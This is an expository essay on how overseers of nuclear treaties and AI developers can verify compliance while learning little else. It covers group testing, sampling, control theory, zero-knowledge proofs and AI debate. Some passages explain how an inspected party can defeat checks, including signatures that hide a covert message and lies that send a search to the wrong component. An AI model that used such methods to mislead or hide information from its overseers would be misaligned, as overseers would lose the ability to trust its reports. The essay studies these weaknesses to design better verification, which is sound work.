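# How much information oversight needs to share without full disclosure

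## What an overseer needs to know and what the inspected party needs to hide

Oversight means checking someone's conduct against a rule, with some power to act if the conduct falls short. Nuclear inspectors do this when they measure a country's plutonium, trade panels when they investigate a subsidy, and regulators when they ask how a company trained an artificial intelligence (AI) model. Each needs information that the other side holds, and the other side often has legitimate reasons to keep some of it secret. Full disclosure would settle many disputes about compliance, but a state or company that expects to lose its secrets to the inspectors may refuse inspection altogether. The practical question is how little information the inspected party can share while still allowing oversight to work.

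In July 1988 American inspectors moved in beside a missile factory at Votkinsk, a closed Soviet city. The United States and the Soviet Union had just agreed to destroy their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres (US State Department, *Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces Treaty*). The factory had once assembled a banned missile, the SS-20, and still assembled a permitted one, the SS-25. The two were hard to tell apart from the outside. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *INF Continuous Portal Monitoring Inspections*, their first stages looked alike and their canisters were similar in size and weight, but the second stage measured 2.87 metres on the SS-20 and 3.07 on the SS-25. The inspectors could watch the gates day and night but could not enter the plant. They could weigh, measure and image any railcar big enough to carry a banned missile, and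 eight times a year they could look inside a canister of their choice.

The *claim* is the precise statement to be checked, here that no missile leaving the gate is an SS-20. The *verifier* is whoever checks it (the American team), and the *inspected party* is the party whose conduct is in question (the Soviet Union). A verifier that can also order a correction is an *overseer*. The *verdict* is the conclusion about whether the claim is true, usually a yes or no, without the evidence behind it. Anything else an inspection reveals is *collateral information*. For example, an X-ray that can measure a rocket stage through its canister might also show how Soviet engineers had built the rest of the missile, which the American team didn't need to know to rule out an SS-20.

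Disclosures that each look harmless can together reveal more than an overseer needs to know. In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) imagines an agreement under which the United States and China declare every AI training run above a certain size. A monitor checking that a run stayed below the limit might ask about chips, network traffic and the work the chips were doing. The answers could reveal how fast the country can mobilise computing power or which buildings serve its intelligence agencies. Narrower reports would each reveal less, but Daley points out that a long series of them might still show how often a laboratory runs experiments, especially to a rival that also has satellite pictures and power-consumption data.

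### Detecting, locating and repairing

Detecting a violation means learning that the claim is false. Locating it means learning which missile, building or dataset is at fault, and repairing it means getting the fault corrected and confirming that the correction worked. An inspector at a factory gate who finds a stage 20 centimetres too short detects and locates the violation at the same time, because the inspector knows which railcar the stage is in. But detecting a violation often doesn't locate it. An auditor who finds a country's plutonium accounts eight kilograms short has detected something serious but may not know where the metal went.

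A verdict alone can be too little information to fix a violation. In *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation*, Marino and Lane (2026) sketch software that would keep an AI system within the law, with an "Inspector" that diagnoses violations and a "Mechanic" that fixes them. They argue that the Inspector cannot just return "non-compliant" or a single score. If a company's training data breaks Article 10 of the European Union's AI Act, the Mechanic needs at least a pointer to the offending dataset and the provision it violates, or it has to repeat the Inspector's work. In a footnote, they concede that an outside auditor or regulator may not have enough access to provide this.

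This design requirement is reasoned rather than measured, and how far it extends depends on why the fault exists. A company that broke a rule by accident may badly need the pointer to its fault. A state that hid a missile on purpose already knows where it is but has no reason to give it up, so the overseer has to find a way to apply pressure. The American strategist Fred Iklé argued in *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements* (1960) that the risk of detection deters a violator only if the violator expects the consequences to outweigh the gains, and that restoring the military balance that existed before the agreement would not be enough. He described the cheater's view of that bargain as "heads you lose, tails we're even" in an essay the following year, quoted by Roberts (2001) in *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"*.

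More information does not automatically help an overseer. *Keeping an Eye on AI (2026)*, a framework for human oversight of AI systems, separates monitoring from intervention. To monitor a system, overseers must have the right information, notice the relevant part and interpret it correctly. To intervene, they need the power and the means to stop or change the system. An inspected party can satisfy a disclosure rule by handing over a million log entries without helping its overseer find or understand the relevant ones.

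### Who has to be told

Oversight has three audiences: the inspector, the body that decides what to do (a government, regulator or treaty body), and the public that has to put up with the burdens of that decision. They need not receive the same amount of information. The Federation of American Scientists account of Votkinsk describes issues and information passing from the site to the two governments and then to the Special Verification Commission in Geneva, where the two sides discussed questions about the treaty. Detail can drop out at each step. An inspector may need the X-ray image, a minister a signed finding that a stage was too short, and a newspaper reader only the conclusion and some reason to believe it.

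If only the inspector sees the information, though, nobody can hold the inspected party to account. Inspectors rarely have the power to impose a penalty, and governments that have it need support to use it. Iklé wrote that evidence of a violation must "impress the public as authoritative and impartial". Roberts gives the "Yellow Rain" affair as an example of evidence that did not. In the 1980s the Reagan administration alleged that the Soviet Union and its allies were using chemical and biological weapons in Afghanistan and Southeast Asia. It failed to persuade many friendly governments, and some concluded that they could not trust American evidence. Roberts adds that other governments may have found it convenient to argue about the evidence, since accepting it would have obliged them to act.

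In a 2018 draft of their theory of secrecy in international organisations, the political scientists Allison Carnegie and Austin Carson give two reasons why publishing a conclusion without the secrets behind it tends to fail. The missing details are often the ones a court or peacekeeping mission would need to act. And the accuser usually has a stake in the outcome, so an accusation without details looks like manipulation. Their remedy, which they set out at book length in *Secrets in Global Governance* (2020), is a trusted intermediary organisation that receives the secrets, checks them and publishes only its conclusions.

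The book's leading example is the war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia. Western governments held satellite photographs and intercepted calls that could tie commanders to atrocities, but were reluctant to reveal how they had obtained them. After the tribunal adopted procedures to protect confidential material, the United States passed on intelligence that helped prosecutors indict Slobodan Milošević and others. The book acknowledges that the public has to take part of the case on trust under this arrangement, and that governments can influence who comes under scrutiny by choosing which secrets to hand over.

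An intermediary also needs the right kind of evidence. *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings (2026)* argues that an AI system's tamper-evident log can prove that nobody altered a record without establishing the fact for which somebody must answer. When the checking is good, though, the public statement can be shorter. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy (2026)* argues that better techniques for verifying training data would let weaker disclosure rules give meaningful guarantees.

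### Reasons for secrecy, and whether an intermediary helps

Carnegie and Carson call information sensitive when its wide release would let others change their behaviour in ways that harm whoever released it. For example, when Germany published drone photographs during the Yugoslav wars, Serbian leaders learned what the drones could see, went back to the mass graves and scattered the evidence. Under this definition, the harm comes from what particular readers do, so whether an intermediary helps depends on who those readers are.

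*Military vulnerability* is the hardest case. As *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) explains, an agreement must yield enough information to detect violations without exposing weaknesses that an adversary could exploit in war. An intermediary offers little protection here, because the information must be kept from a rival state with a capable intelligence service. One official told Carnegie and Carson that member states expect a few governments known for cyber espionage to get into some of the organisation's systems. Carnegie and Carson reply that the systems still keep everyone else out, and that states will share more if the risk falls, even if it does not fall to zero. Their reply is reasonable for secrets that do more damage the more people know them, but much less reassuring when a secret matters mainly to one enemy and that enemy is one of the governments expected to get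 in.

*Weapons knowledge* raises a different difficulty because the inspector could leak it. The centrifuges that enrich uranium for power stations can also enrich it for bombs, and an inspector who studies them closely will remember the design. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons. Its safeguards glossary describes a special kind of visit to centrifuge plants, in which inspectors can enter the centrifuge halls at short notice under an arrangement meant to detect diversion while protecting sensitive details of the process. A trusted intermediary helps with this problem only if it can work without seeing the secret. This is why instruments that display only a verdict are attractive, as are zero-knowledge proofs, which are mathematical procedures that convince a verifier that a claim is true and reveal nothing else.

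An intermediary does much better with *trade secrets*. Carnegie and Carson recount that when the European Union accused South Korea of unfair support for its shipbuilders, South Korea refused to reveal what its shipyards paid for their inputs, saying that competitors would benefit. The Europeans could not tell whether it was protecting its firms or hiding a violation. An adjudicator who can read the figures in confidence can settle that question without revealing them to competitors. The nuclear inspectors have an encouraging record of keeping secrets. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) quotes an agency report that found no substantiated case of unauthorised disclosure since 1970. That record may not carry over to AI. *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?* (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, 2026) puts the pay of international nuclear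 and chemical inspectors at $80,000 to $130,000 a year, against $500,000 to $3 million for senior engineers at the leading AI developers. An AI inspector who changed jobs would probably go to one of the companies under inspection, or to its competitor.

An intermediary also works well for *personal data*, such as health records, because an overseer usually needs totals or patterns and rarely names. The data could still leak, and that risk falls on patients or users who had no say in the arrangement.

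*Test questions* are an unusual case because the verifier holds the secret. A developer that sees the questions in advance can train its model on them, and the score then measures memory. An independent body can prevent this by keeping the questions and running the test itself, but only if it also controls the computer the model runs on. If the model runs on the developer's machines, the developer can record every question as it arrives, and the test may be useless by the end of the day.

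### Missed violations, false alarms and detection probability

A verifier can pass a party that is cheating, which is a missed violation, or accuse one that is not, which is a false alarm. The term "false positive" is best avoided, because Marino and Lane use it for a missed violation and most statisticians would use it for a false alarm. The IAEA generally sets its false alarm probability at a small value such as 1 per cent. Over 100 independent tests of an entirely honest state, the chance of at least one false alarm is still about 63 per cent. Somebody has to investigate each one, usually by asking for more access, which tries the inspected party's patience and exposes more of its secrets.

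*Detection probability* is the chance that the verifier notices a violation of a stated size within a stated time. It depends on the chance of looking in the right place and the chance of recognising what is there. Suppose a factory ships 80 canisters a year, one of them holds a banned missile, and inspectors open eight at random. They have a 10 per cent chance of opening the right one. If they would recognise the missile only nine times out of ten, the detection probability drops to 9 per cent. If ten canisters hold banned missiles, the chance of opening at least one of them rises to about 67 per cent. (These numbers are invented; at Votkinsk the openings supplemented the weighing and measuring of every large railcar.) The agency usually sets the detection probability for this kind of sampling at 20 per cent (low), 50 per cent (medium) or 90 per cent (high).

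The amount of material diverted and the time taken to detect it matter as much as the percentage. The IAEA's threshold for plutonium is eight kilograms, the amount at which it cannot rule out that a state could make a bomb. It estimates that a state could turn plutonium metal into weapon components in seven to ten days, but would need three to twelve months with low-enriched uranium. An alarm four weeks after a diversion would therefore come early enough for low-enriched uranium but too late for plutonium metal.

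A verifier can always reduce false alarms by demanding stronger evidence before it objects, but it will then miss more violations. To reduce both, it needs more or better data, which the inspected party is trying to withhold. Statistics cannot determine how much data is enough. In early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year to police a complete ban on nuclear tests, and the United States asked for seven, at a time when seismologists could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake. Daley reads both numbers as political judgements about how much doubt each government could tolerate. The treaty the two governments signed later that year did not ban underground tests.

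Theory can show what a verifier could learn, and what secrets the inspected party would reveal, if certain assumptions hold. Experiments can show whether a method works on warheads or AI models whose true condition the experimenters already know. Designs can show that the parts of a system might fit together. Records of practice can show what parties with real secrets accepted and which violations were detected, but not how many went undetected.

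## How much information it takes to detect, locate and repair a fault

Suppose the inspected party has a machine with 1,000 components. Each component has a dial with 256 settings, and one dial is set wrong. The information an overseer gets is measured in *bits*. One bit can answer a yes-or-no question, and n bits can distinguish 2ⁿ possibilities. Describing one dial's setting takes 8 bits, because 2⁸ is 256, so describing the whole machine takes 8,000 bits.

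Describing the settings of 1,000 dials at 8 bits each takes 8,000 bits. If one dial is wrong, an overseer can detect the fault with a single yes-or-no answer, which is one bit. Locating the dial takes about 10 more bits, since 10 bits can distinguish 1,024 possibilities, and specifying the correct setting takes another 8. The total is 19 bits, about a quarter of 1 per cent of full disclosure.

The overseer can find the one wrong dial among 1,000 components with ten yes-or-no questions by halving the list of candidates each time. It first asks whether the wrong dial is among components 1 to 500. If so, it asks about components 1 to 250, and if not, about 501 to 750. The list shrinks from 1,000 to 500, 250, 125, 63 and so on until one component remains. The overseer learns that the other 999 dials are right without learning the position of any of them.

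### More than one fault

Mathematicians call this kind of search *group testing*. It began in 1943, when Robert Dorfman proposed screening American conscripts for syphilis by testing mixed blood samples from groups of men. A negative result would clear everyone in the group.

*Group Testing* (Aldridge, Johnson and Scarlett, 2019) derives the minimum number of tests by counting. T yes-or-no tests can come out in 2ᵀ ways, and each possible pattern of faults must produce a different outcome for the overseer to tell them apart. So 2ᵀ must be at least the number of possible patterns. Two wrong dials among 1,000 can form 499,500 pairs, so locating both takes at least 19 one-bit answers. Locating ten takes at least 78. Specifying the correct settings for those ten adds 80 bits, bringing the total to about 2 per cent of full disclosure.

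Once about 37 per cent of the components are faulty, no method that has to be certain of its result needs fewer checks than testing each one separately. If an overseer looking for one faulty component stops after seven answers instead of ten, its chance of identifying it is at most 128 in 1,000.

Knowing how the machine tends to fail reduces the number of questions needed to locate a fault. *Group Testing on General Set-Systems* (2022) covers cases in which only certain patterns of faults can occur, and the minimum is again log₂ of the number of possible patterns. If the components sit in 20 cabinets and a fault always disables one whole cabinet, five yes-or-no answers are enough to locate it.

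### Checking a random sample

Pooled questions need an instrument that can examine many items at once. Inspectors often have to open items one by one, so they check a random sample. Suppose 10 of 1,000 items break the rule and an inspector opens 100. The chance that the first offending item lies outside the sample is 900 in 1,000. If it does, the chance for the next is 899 in 999, and so on for all ten:

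(900/1,000) × (899/999) × … × (891/991) ≈ 0.347

The inspector therefore finds at least one of the ten about 65 per cent of the time. To raise that to 95 per cent, the chance of missing all ten has to fall to 5 per cent. If the inspector opens a fraction f of the items, the chance of missing all ten is roughly (1 − f)¹⁰, which equals 0.05 when f ≈ 0.26. The exact calculation gives 258 items.

If only one item breaks the rule, the inspector has to open 950 to have the same 95 per cent chance of finding it. In a larger population, the inspector can open a smaller share. When 100 of 10,000 items break the rule, 294 openings are enough, less than 3 per cent of the total. Sampling therefore suits rules under which only a large violation matters. The CIA's *SALT II*, a paper on verifying the 1979 US–Soviet strategic arms agreement, sets that kind of standard. It requires verification to catch weapons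 in strategically significant numbers, but not every technical breach.

Sampling also exposes a lot of information. If opening a component shows the position of its dial, a sample of 258 reveals 2,064 bits, nearly all about components that comply. On average, the inspector opens only two or three of the ten offenders, so somebody still has to find the rest before the inspected party can repair them.

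### Correcting a system that keeps changing

An overseer of a running system has to keep correcting it as new faults appear. Ashby (1956), in *An Introduction to Cybernetics*, called the basic constraint the *law of requisite variety*: to block every disturbance completely, a regulator needs at least as many different responses as there are disturbances. Principia Cybernetica Web's *The Law of Requisite Variety* gives it as an inequality:

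V(E) ≥ V(D) − V(R) − K

V is variety, the number of distinguishable possibilities, and is easiest to measure here in bits. D is the set of disturbances, R the set of the regulator's responses, and E the set of outcomes that matter. K is how much disturbance the system absorbs without the regulator's help.

In the machine, any one of 1,000 dials can slip by 1 to 255 notches, which makes 255,000 possible disturbances, or about 18 bits. Suppose the overseer has only 1,000 possible orders, each of the form "turn this dial back one notch". That is about 10 bits of response, so about 8 bits of variety remain in the outcome. The overseer can choose the right dial but can't fully correct a slip of more than one notch with a single order.

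The law depends on how one counts disturbances, which *What is a Systems Approach?* (2008) calls its key assumption for real applications. *From Big Data To Important Information* (2016) says that a large-scale controller need not match microscopic differences in its surroundings. If the rule depends only on which sixteenth of the dial the pointer is in, 4 bits can replace the 8 bits for the setting.

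An overseer with more power to act can sometimes manage with less information. Touchette and Lloyd prove in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control* that each bit a controller observes can reduce its uncertainty about a system by at most one bit more than it could without observing. For example, if a switch may be on or off, a controller that can only flip it or leave it alone needs one bit to be sure it ends up off, but a controller that can force it off needs none. Likewise, an overseer that can order all 1,000 dials reset to a safe position doesn't have to find the wrong one, though the inspected party may accept a reset less readily than an inspection.

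Faults that grow set a minimum rate of feedback. Control theorists describe a linear system by its *eigenvalues*, the factors by which different parts of its deviation from target multiply at each step if nobody intervenes. A part with an eigenvalue of 0.5 dies away on its own, while a part with an eigenvalue of 2 doubles. The *data-rate theorem*, which *Invariance Properties of Controlled Stochastic Nonlinear Systems under Information Constraints* (2019) credits to several groups of authors, gives the rate R, in bits per step, that feedback has to exceed:

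R > Σ log₂|λᵢ|

The sum covers only eigenvalues λᵢ with magnitude above 1. A system with eigenvalues of 2, 4 and 0.5, for example, requires more than 1 + 2 = 3 bits per step.

A system with a single eigenvalue of 2 has a threshold of 1 bit per step. Suppose the controller knows that the deviation is at most 8 units from zero. Without feedback, that bound grows to 16, then 32. One bit per step, indicating whether the deviation is above or below zero, lets the controller place it within 4 units of a known midpoint. The controller cancels the midpoint, the remaining deviation doubles, and the bound returns to 8. But if an outside disturbance can also push the system by up to 1 unit per step, the bound rises to 9, 10, 11 and so on. Three possible messages per step (lower, middle or upper third), or about 1.58 bits, are enough to stop this growth. A bound of 3 units then shrinks to 1, doubles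 to 2, and returns to 3 when the disturbance is added.

*Exact minimum number of bits to stabilize a linear system* (Kostina, Peres and colleagues, 2018) proves that three possible messages per step are also necessary and sufficient for an eigenvalue of 2 when the random pushes have no fixed upper limit, as long as extreme pushes are rare enough. If the message length can vary from step to step, an average close to 1 bit is enough.

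A large disclosure at the start cannot replace regular feedback. Twenty extra bits would narrow the initial range by a factor of about a million, but a deviation that doubles at each step would undo that in 20 steps. The same threshold limits how much a measurement can be blurred to protect a secret. *How Much Sensing Information Is Needed to Control an Unstable Linear System?* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proves that the measurements themselves must carry at least this much information about the growing part, however good the later analysis. Stability only means that the deviation stays bounded. *LQG Control with Minimum Directed Information* (2015) shows that the rate needed for a chosen level of performance also depends on the noise, whereas the minimum for stability does not.

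Nobody can use the theorem to calculate how often a regulator should audit a company, because a company is not a linear system with known eigenvalues. Even for engineered nonlinear systems, *Action-Directed Information for Distributed Control and Agentic Interaction* (2026) warns that the corresponding formula does not automatically give the threshold, and that a machine can stay predictable after a fault while following the wrong path. For oversight, the theorem is mainly a reason to require more frequent reports where violations can grow faster.

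### How much a short report can leak

The inspected party can use the same counting to limit how much it reveals. A report of k bytes has at most 2 to the power 8k possible forms, so it can carry at most 8k bits of the secret. A one-byte report on the machine can leak at most 8 of the machine's 8,000 bits, even if the report's author tries to leak as much as possible.

The limit applies to everything the reader can observe. If the author can also choose in which of 1,000 milliseconds to send the report, the timing can carry about 10 more bits. Information also accumulates across reports, so a thousand one-byte reports, one per component, could disclose the whole machine. This accumulation is behind Daley's worry about long series of harmless declarations.

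A small leak can be disastrous if it contains the right bits. *The history of subliminal channels* (Simmons, 1998) describes a protocol that the United States considered in 1978 to let the Soviet Union count the Minuteman missiles in a field of 1,000 silos without learning which silos held them. Trucks would have shuffled 100 missiles among the silos, and a Soviet sensor in each silo would have sent Moscow one digitally signed bit indicating whether a missile was there (Ross Anderson, *Nuclear Command and Control*). Ten smuggled bits would have been enough to identify a silo, just as ten yes-or-no answers are enough to locate one wrong dial among 1,000.

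The sensor could hide the address in its signature. Some signature methods start from a random number, so the same verdict can have many valid signatures. A sensor could try random numbers until ten agreed bits of the signature spelled out the address. Simmons, in *The Subliminal Channel and Digital Signatures*, states the general limit: a message with r authentication bits can hide a covert message shorter than r bits, but doing so weakens the authentication. The leak could therefore be much longer than the one-bit verdict. Anderson's remedy is a method such as RSA, which can leave the signer no random choice. The United States never used the protocol, and ScienceBlogs (2018) reports Simmons's explanation that it cost too much. It also reports a reader's doubt that the missile was the Minuteman, but the calculation would be the same for a different missile.

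### Hidden faults and false answers

The overseer of the machine needed only 19 bits because somebody else held the 8,000-bit list of right settings and compared the dials with it. An overseer that must compare them itself also needs the list, which amounts to full disclosure. Roger Conant and Ashby stated the general point in the title of a 1970 article, "Every Good Regulator of a System Must be a Model of that System", which Crutchfield revisits in *Requisite Complexity*. An overseer can also have a model that is wrong. For example, a controller that expects deviations to double when they actually quadruple will plan for just over 1 bit per step when it needs more than 2.

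An incomplete list of possible faults can lead the overseer to the wrong component. Suppose it writes each component's number in binary and fixes ten pooled tests in advance. Test 1 covers every component whose last digit is 1, test 2 covers every component whose second-last digit is 1, and so on. If exactly one component is faulty, the positive tests give its number. But if components 5 (binary 101) and 10 (binary 1010) are both faulty, the tests give 1111, which is component 15, even though that component has no fault. Sampling has a similar weakness, since an inspector drawing from a declared inventory will never open an item that the inspected party left off it.

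An inspected party with a reason to cheat can exploit these gaps deliberately, though some of the results survive.

| Result | Inspected party chooses where to hide the fault | Inspected party chooses what to report |
|---|---|---|
| Halving the list of suspects | Holds | Fails after one lie |
| Pooled tests fixed in advance | Can fail if the party sees the tests first | Fails |
| Random sampling | Holds if every item is on the list and the draw comes last | Fails if the party can fake or swap items |
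| Data-rate theorem | Minimum holds, but meeting it may not be enough | Minimum holds, but false reports don't count towards it |
| Report-length limit on leakage | Holds | Holds |

Secrecy and timing account for much of the difference. Randomly drawn pooled tests work as well against a deliberately placed fault as against an accidental one, provided that the party placed the fault before it could learn which tests were drawn. A party that sees the tests first can look for a pattern of faults that the tests cannot distinguish from another. Aldridge and colleagues show that the number of tests needed to rule out such patterns grows roughly with the square of the number of faults if the tests are fixed in advance, but roughly in proportion to the number of faults if each test can depend on earlier results.

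An overseer can overcome random errors with fairly few extra answers. If each answer has an independent 10 per cent chance of being wrong, the minimum for locating one fault rises from about 10 answers to about 19, by the formula in *Non-adaptive probabilistic group testing with noisy measurements* (2011). Lies are worse because the liar can pick the answer that matters most. If the wrong dial is among the first 500 and the inspected party denies this in answer to the first question, nine truthful answers will then lead the overseer to a component with nothing wrong. Checking that component directly would expose the contradiction but would not find the fault. Asking more questions doesn't help if the same party can falsify every answer. The overseer needs some answers from a source that the party does not control, such as a laboratory that signs its results. *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?*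 (Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız, 2026) proves that such an arrangement can also keep the underlying data secret.

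## Mathematical proofs that reveal only a verdict

The overseer of the 1,000-dial machine relied on someone else to compare the dials with the right settings. If the inspected party makes that comparison, the overseer has only its word for the result. A zero-knowledge proof lets the inspected party make the comparison, keep the settings secret and still convince a verifier who suspects it of lying. Cryptographers call the party that makes the claim the *prover* and the secret evidence behind the claim the *witness*, which for the machine would be the 1,000 settings.

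### Completeness, soundness and zero knowledge

A written proof usually gives away more than its conclusion. *The Knowledge Complexity of Interactive Proof Systems* (Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff, 1989) replaces it with an exchange of messages between a prover and a verifier. Both can toss coins in private, and the verifier ends by accepting or rejecting the claim. The exchange has *completeness* if the verifier almost always accepts a true claim from an honest prover. It has *soundness* if the verifier almost always rejects a false claim, whatever the prover does. The verifier doesn't need to trust the prover or know what program the prover is running, as long as it can trust its own coin tosses.

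The conversation is *zero-knowledge* if the verifier gains nothing from it except confidence that the claim is true. Goldwasser and colleagues make this precise by asking whether the verifier could have written the conversation itself. A *simulator* is a program that is given a true claim but has no witness and no contact with the prover. If it can produce fake conversations that no practical test can tell from real ones, the verifier could have run the simulator instead of talking to the prover, so the real conversation gave it no useful information beyond the truth of the claim.

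This has to hold even for a verifier that breaks the rules, and the 1989 paper gives an example of what can go wrong. A number is a *square modulo x* if it is the remainder when some square number is divided by x. For example, 2 is a square modulo 7 because 9 leaves a remainder of 2, but 3 is not, because no square leaves a remainder of 3. At the time, nobody knew a fast way to recognise squares modulo a very large x without knowing x's factors.

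Suppose a prover can recognise squares modulo a large composite number, which the verifier cannot do, and claims that y is not a square. The verifier secretly tosses a coin to decide whether to send a random square or a random square multiplied by y, and the prover has to say which it received. The prover can always tell them apart if y is not a square. If y is a square, the two look alike, and a lying prover has about one chance in a million of answering correctly 20 times in a row. An honest verifier learns nothing from the answers because it already knows them. But a dishonest verifier could send 42 and learn whether it is a square. An inspector who is free to choose the questions could exploit an honest host in the same way. Goldwasser and colleagues give a protocol without this weakness.

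### Three colours and a hundred edges

Zero-knowledge proofs would be of little use for oversight if they worked only for number theory. Goldreich, Micali and Wigderson (1991), in *Proofs that Yield Nothing But Their Validity*, proved that they exist for every claim in a class called NP, which covers any claim whose evidence a computer could check quickly if it had it. The result assumes either secure encryption or some physical way of hiding information. (Physicists have designed tests of the physical kind for nuclear warheads, which the section on warhead experiments describes.)

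The standard demonstration uses a colouring puzzle. A graph is a set of points with lines, called edges, joining some of the pairs. The puzzle is to colour every point red, green or blue so that no edge joins two points of the same colour. Checking a colouring is easy, but finding one can be extremely hard. Any NP claim can be translated into a graph that has such a colouring exactly when the claim is true, so a protocol for this puzzle works for every NP claim.

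Suppose the graph has 100 edges and the prover claims to know a colouring. Each round has four steps:

1. The prover shuffles the three colours at random, so that every red point might become blue, and puts the colour of each point in its own sealed envelope.
2. The verifier picks one edge at random.
3. The prover opens the two envelopes at the ends of that edge.
4. The verifier rejects the claim if the colours match. Otherwise the prover reshuffles the colours and they play another round.

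A prover with a real colouring passes every round, but one without it must leave at least one edge with matching colours at both ends. If the graph has 100 edges, that prover has at most a 99 per cent chance of passing each round. Its chance of passing 500 rounds is at most 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.7 per cent, and after 1,375 rounds the limit is about one in a million. A graph with 10,000 edges would need about 50,000 rounds to reach the same 0.7 per cent, so proofs about real AI models use more efficient methods.

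The verifier sees two different random colours in each round, and the reshuffling stops it from combining rounds to work out the colouring of the whole graph. A simulator can fake this by guessing an edge in advance, putting two different colours at its ends and filling the other envelopes with anything. It then runs the verifier's program to see which edge the program picks. If the guess was wrong, the simulator rewinds the program and tries again, needing about 100 attempts per round on average. The resulting transcript contains everything that Stinson's textbook *Cryptography* lists in a real one: the sealed colours, the chosen edge, the two opened colours and the random numbers that unsealed them.

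Because the verifier could easily have forged the transcript, it is not evidence for anyone else. This is useful to the mathematician in the title of Blum's *How to Prove a Theorem So No One Else Can Claim It* (1986), who wants to convince a rival without letting the rival take the credit. It is a problem for oversight, because a minister who reads an arms inspector's record of 500 perfect rounds still has to trust the inspector. Cryptographers can make a proof that anyone can check later by using a public formula to choose the edges, but this requires further assumptions about the formula.

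### Commitments

A *commitment* is the digital version of a sealed envelope, a short string that fixes a value without revealing it. It has to be *hiding*, so that the verifier cannot read the value early, and *binding*, so that the prover cannot change it later. The prover can make one by joining the value to a long random number and publishing a *hash* of the two, a fixed-length fingerprint that nobody knows how to reverse or to match with different contents. To open the commitment, the prover reveals the value and the random number, and the verifier recomputes the hash. If the prover hashed a colour without the random number, the verifier could hash "red", "green" and "blue" and see which one matched.

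A prover can also commit to a long list with one fingerprint. The owner of the machine could make a commitment for each of the 1,000 dials, hash the commitments in pairs, hash those hashes in pairs, and continue until one hash remained, forming what is called a *Merkle tree*. To open one dial later, the owner reveals its setting, its random number and ten other hashes, which total about 320 bytes if each is 32 bytes long. The other 999 settings stay hidden. If the owner publishes the final hash before the inspector draws a random sample, the owner can't change a setting after learning which dials the inspector will open, but could still have entered false settings from the start.

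A commitment can reveal information even when its contents stay hidden. *Compact and Selective Disclosure for Verifiable Credentials* (2025) deals with digital credentials that let the holder show some facts and withhold others, such as proving their age without giving their address. Some existing formats reveal the number or position of the withheld facts. A state that committed to a list of its data centres in such a format could keep every address secret and still reveal how many there were.

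### When checking needs a laboratory

These proofs assume that a verifier who had the witness could check the claim by computation alone. Many claims also require outside judgment or measurement. Chiesa and colleagues give the example of a company that wants to convince a partner that its AI-designed drug molecule has certain properties. Only laboratory tests can confirm those properties, and the molecule's structure is a trade secret. The partner would need a sample to run the tests independently, but it could work out the structure from that sample.

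They model the laboratory as an *oracle*, a source that answers questions without showing how it got the answers. Their main theorem is that no zero-knowledge method works for every claim of this kind, even if the verifier is allowed to spend much longer checking than the original computation took.

The proof uses a table with a row for every possible molecule and a column for every test. An entry is 0 if the molecule passes the test and 1 if it fails. The company claims that some molecule passes every test, and the witness is the structure of that molecule. In the theorem, each entry is set by an independent coin toss, and a table with m tests has 2ᵐ molecules. A table with ten tests has 1,024 molecules, each with a 1 in 1,024 chance of passing them all. The chance that no molecule passes them all is (1,023/1,024)¹⁰²⁴, about 37 per cent, and it stays near that value for larger tables. A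 table with 100 tests has far too many molecules for anyone to find a successful one by trial and error.

Now suppose that somebody has invented a proof method that is complete, sound and private. A company with no successful molecule could try to cheat as follows:

1. It picks a molecule at random.
2. It runs the honest company's proof program on that molecule. Whenever the program asks the laboratory about the molecule, the cheat changes the answer to "pass". It leaves answers about other molecules alone.
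3. It sends the program's messages to the partner, who can consult the real laboratory.

An honest company, by contrast, has a molecule that passes every test. The partner receives the same messages in both cases, and the laboratory gives it the same answers about every other molecule. Yet the partner has to accept the honest company and reject the cheat. It can tell them apart only by asking the laboratory about this particular molecule, which requires knowing its structure. So when the company is honest, the partner must usually end up knowing the secret structure.

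Chiesa and colleagues quantify the conflict. For large tables, the probabilities of rejecting a true claim, accepting a false one and letting the partner recover a successful molecule add up to more than 0.36, so at least one of the three is above 12 per cent. The conflict remains under a weaker privacy condition that lets the partner learn a good deal about the molecule but not recover the whole structure or find another molecule that would pass.

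The theorem rules out a universal method but not private checks of particular claims. Similar molecules often behave alike, so real test results are not independent coin tosses, and a check could make use of that. Spot checks, in which a verifier repeats only a few of the questions, are less promising. They can work when a few wrong laboratory answers would not change the conclusion, but in the drug example even one question contains the entire structure.

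### A second AI does not restore secrecy

In AI *debate*, which Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed in 2018, two AI systems argue opposite sides of a claim before a weaker judge. This can help the judge check computations much too large for it to repeat, so it might also help the judge check claims about secret information.

If both debaters know the molecule, the dishonest one can reveal it to the judge. If only the debater defending the claim knows it, the opponent and the judge may still share what they learn, so it must stay hidden even from the two of them together. Chiesa and colleagues therefore treat the opponent and judge as one verifier that runs both their programs side by side. A private debate would then amount to a private proof by a single prover, which the theorem has already ruled out. The argument does not cover an opponent that needs too much computing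 time to be usable in practice.

### Signed answers, and whom to trust

The impossibility result assumes that the partner must repeat a question to know that the answer is genuine. A digital signature removes that need. The laboratory uses a secret key to sign each result together with the structure it tested. Anyone with the matching public key can then check the signature without contacting the laboratory.

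Showing the partner the signed results would reveal the molecule's structure. The company instead proves in zero knowledge that it has a molecule and a set of results, that every signature is valid and that the results support the claim. Checking those facts takes only computation, so the claim is now an ordinary NP claim. To prove a false claim, the company would need to forge a signature. In the paper's simple version, a cheating company has up to about a three-quarters chance of passing one session, but its chance of passing 100 sessions is at most about three in ten trillion. The partner's work grows very slowly with the size of the company's computation. The construction relies on secure hash functions.

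The partner now has to trust the laboratory to sign only genuine results and to guard its key. The company has to trust the laboratory with the structure, because the laboratory sees every question. Similarly, in the paper's medical example, an employer can learn that an employee is fit to work at heights without seeing the medical records, but the physician who signs the judgments has to see those records. If the source is a database or another AI model, secure hardware could do the signing.

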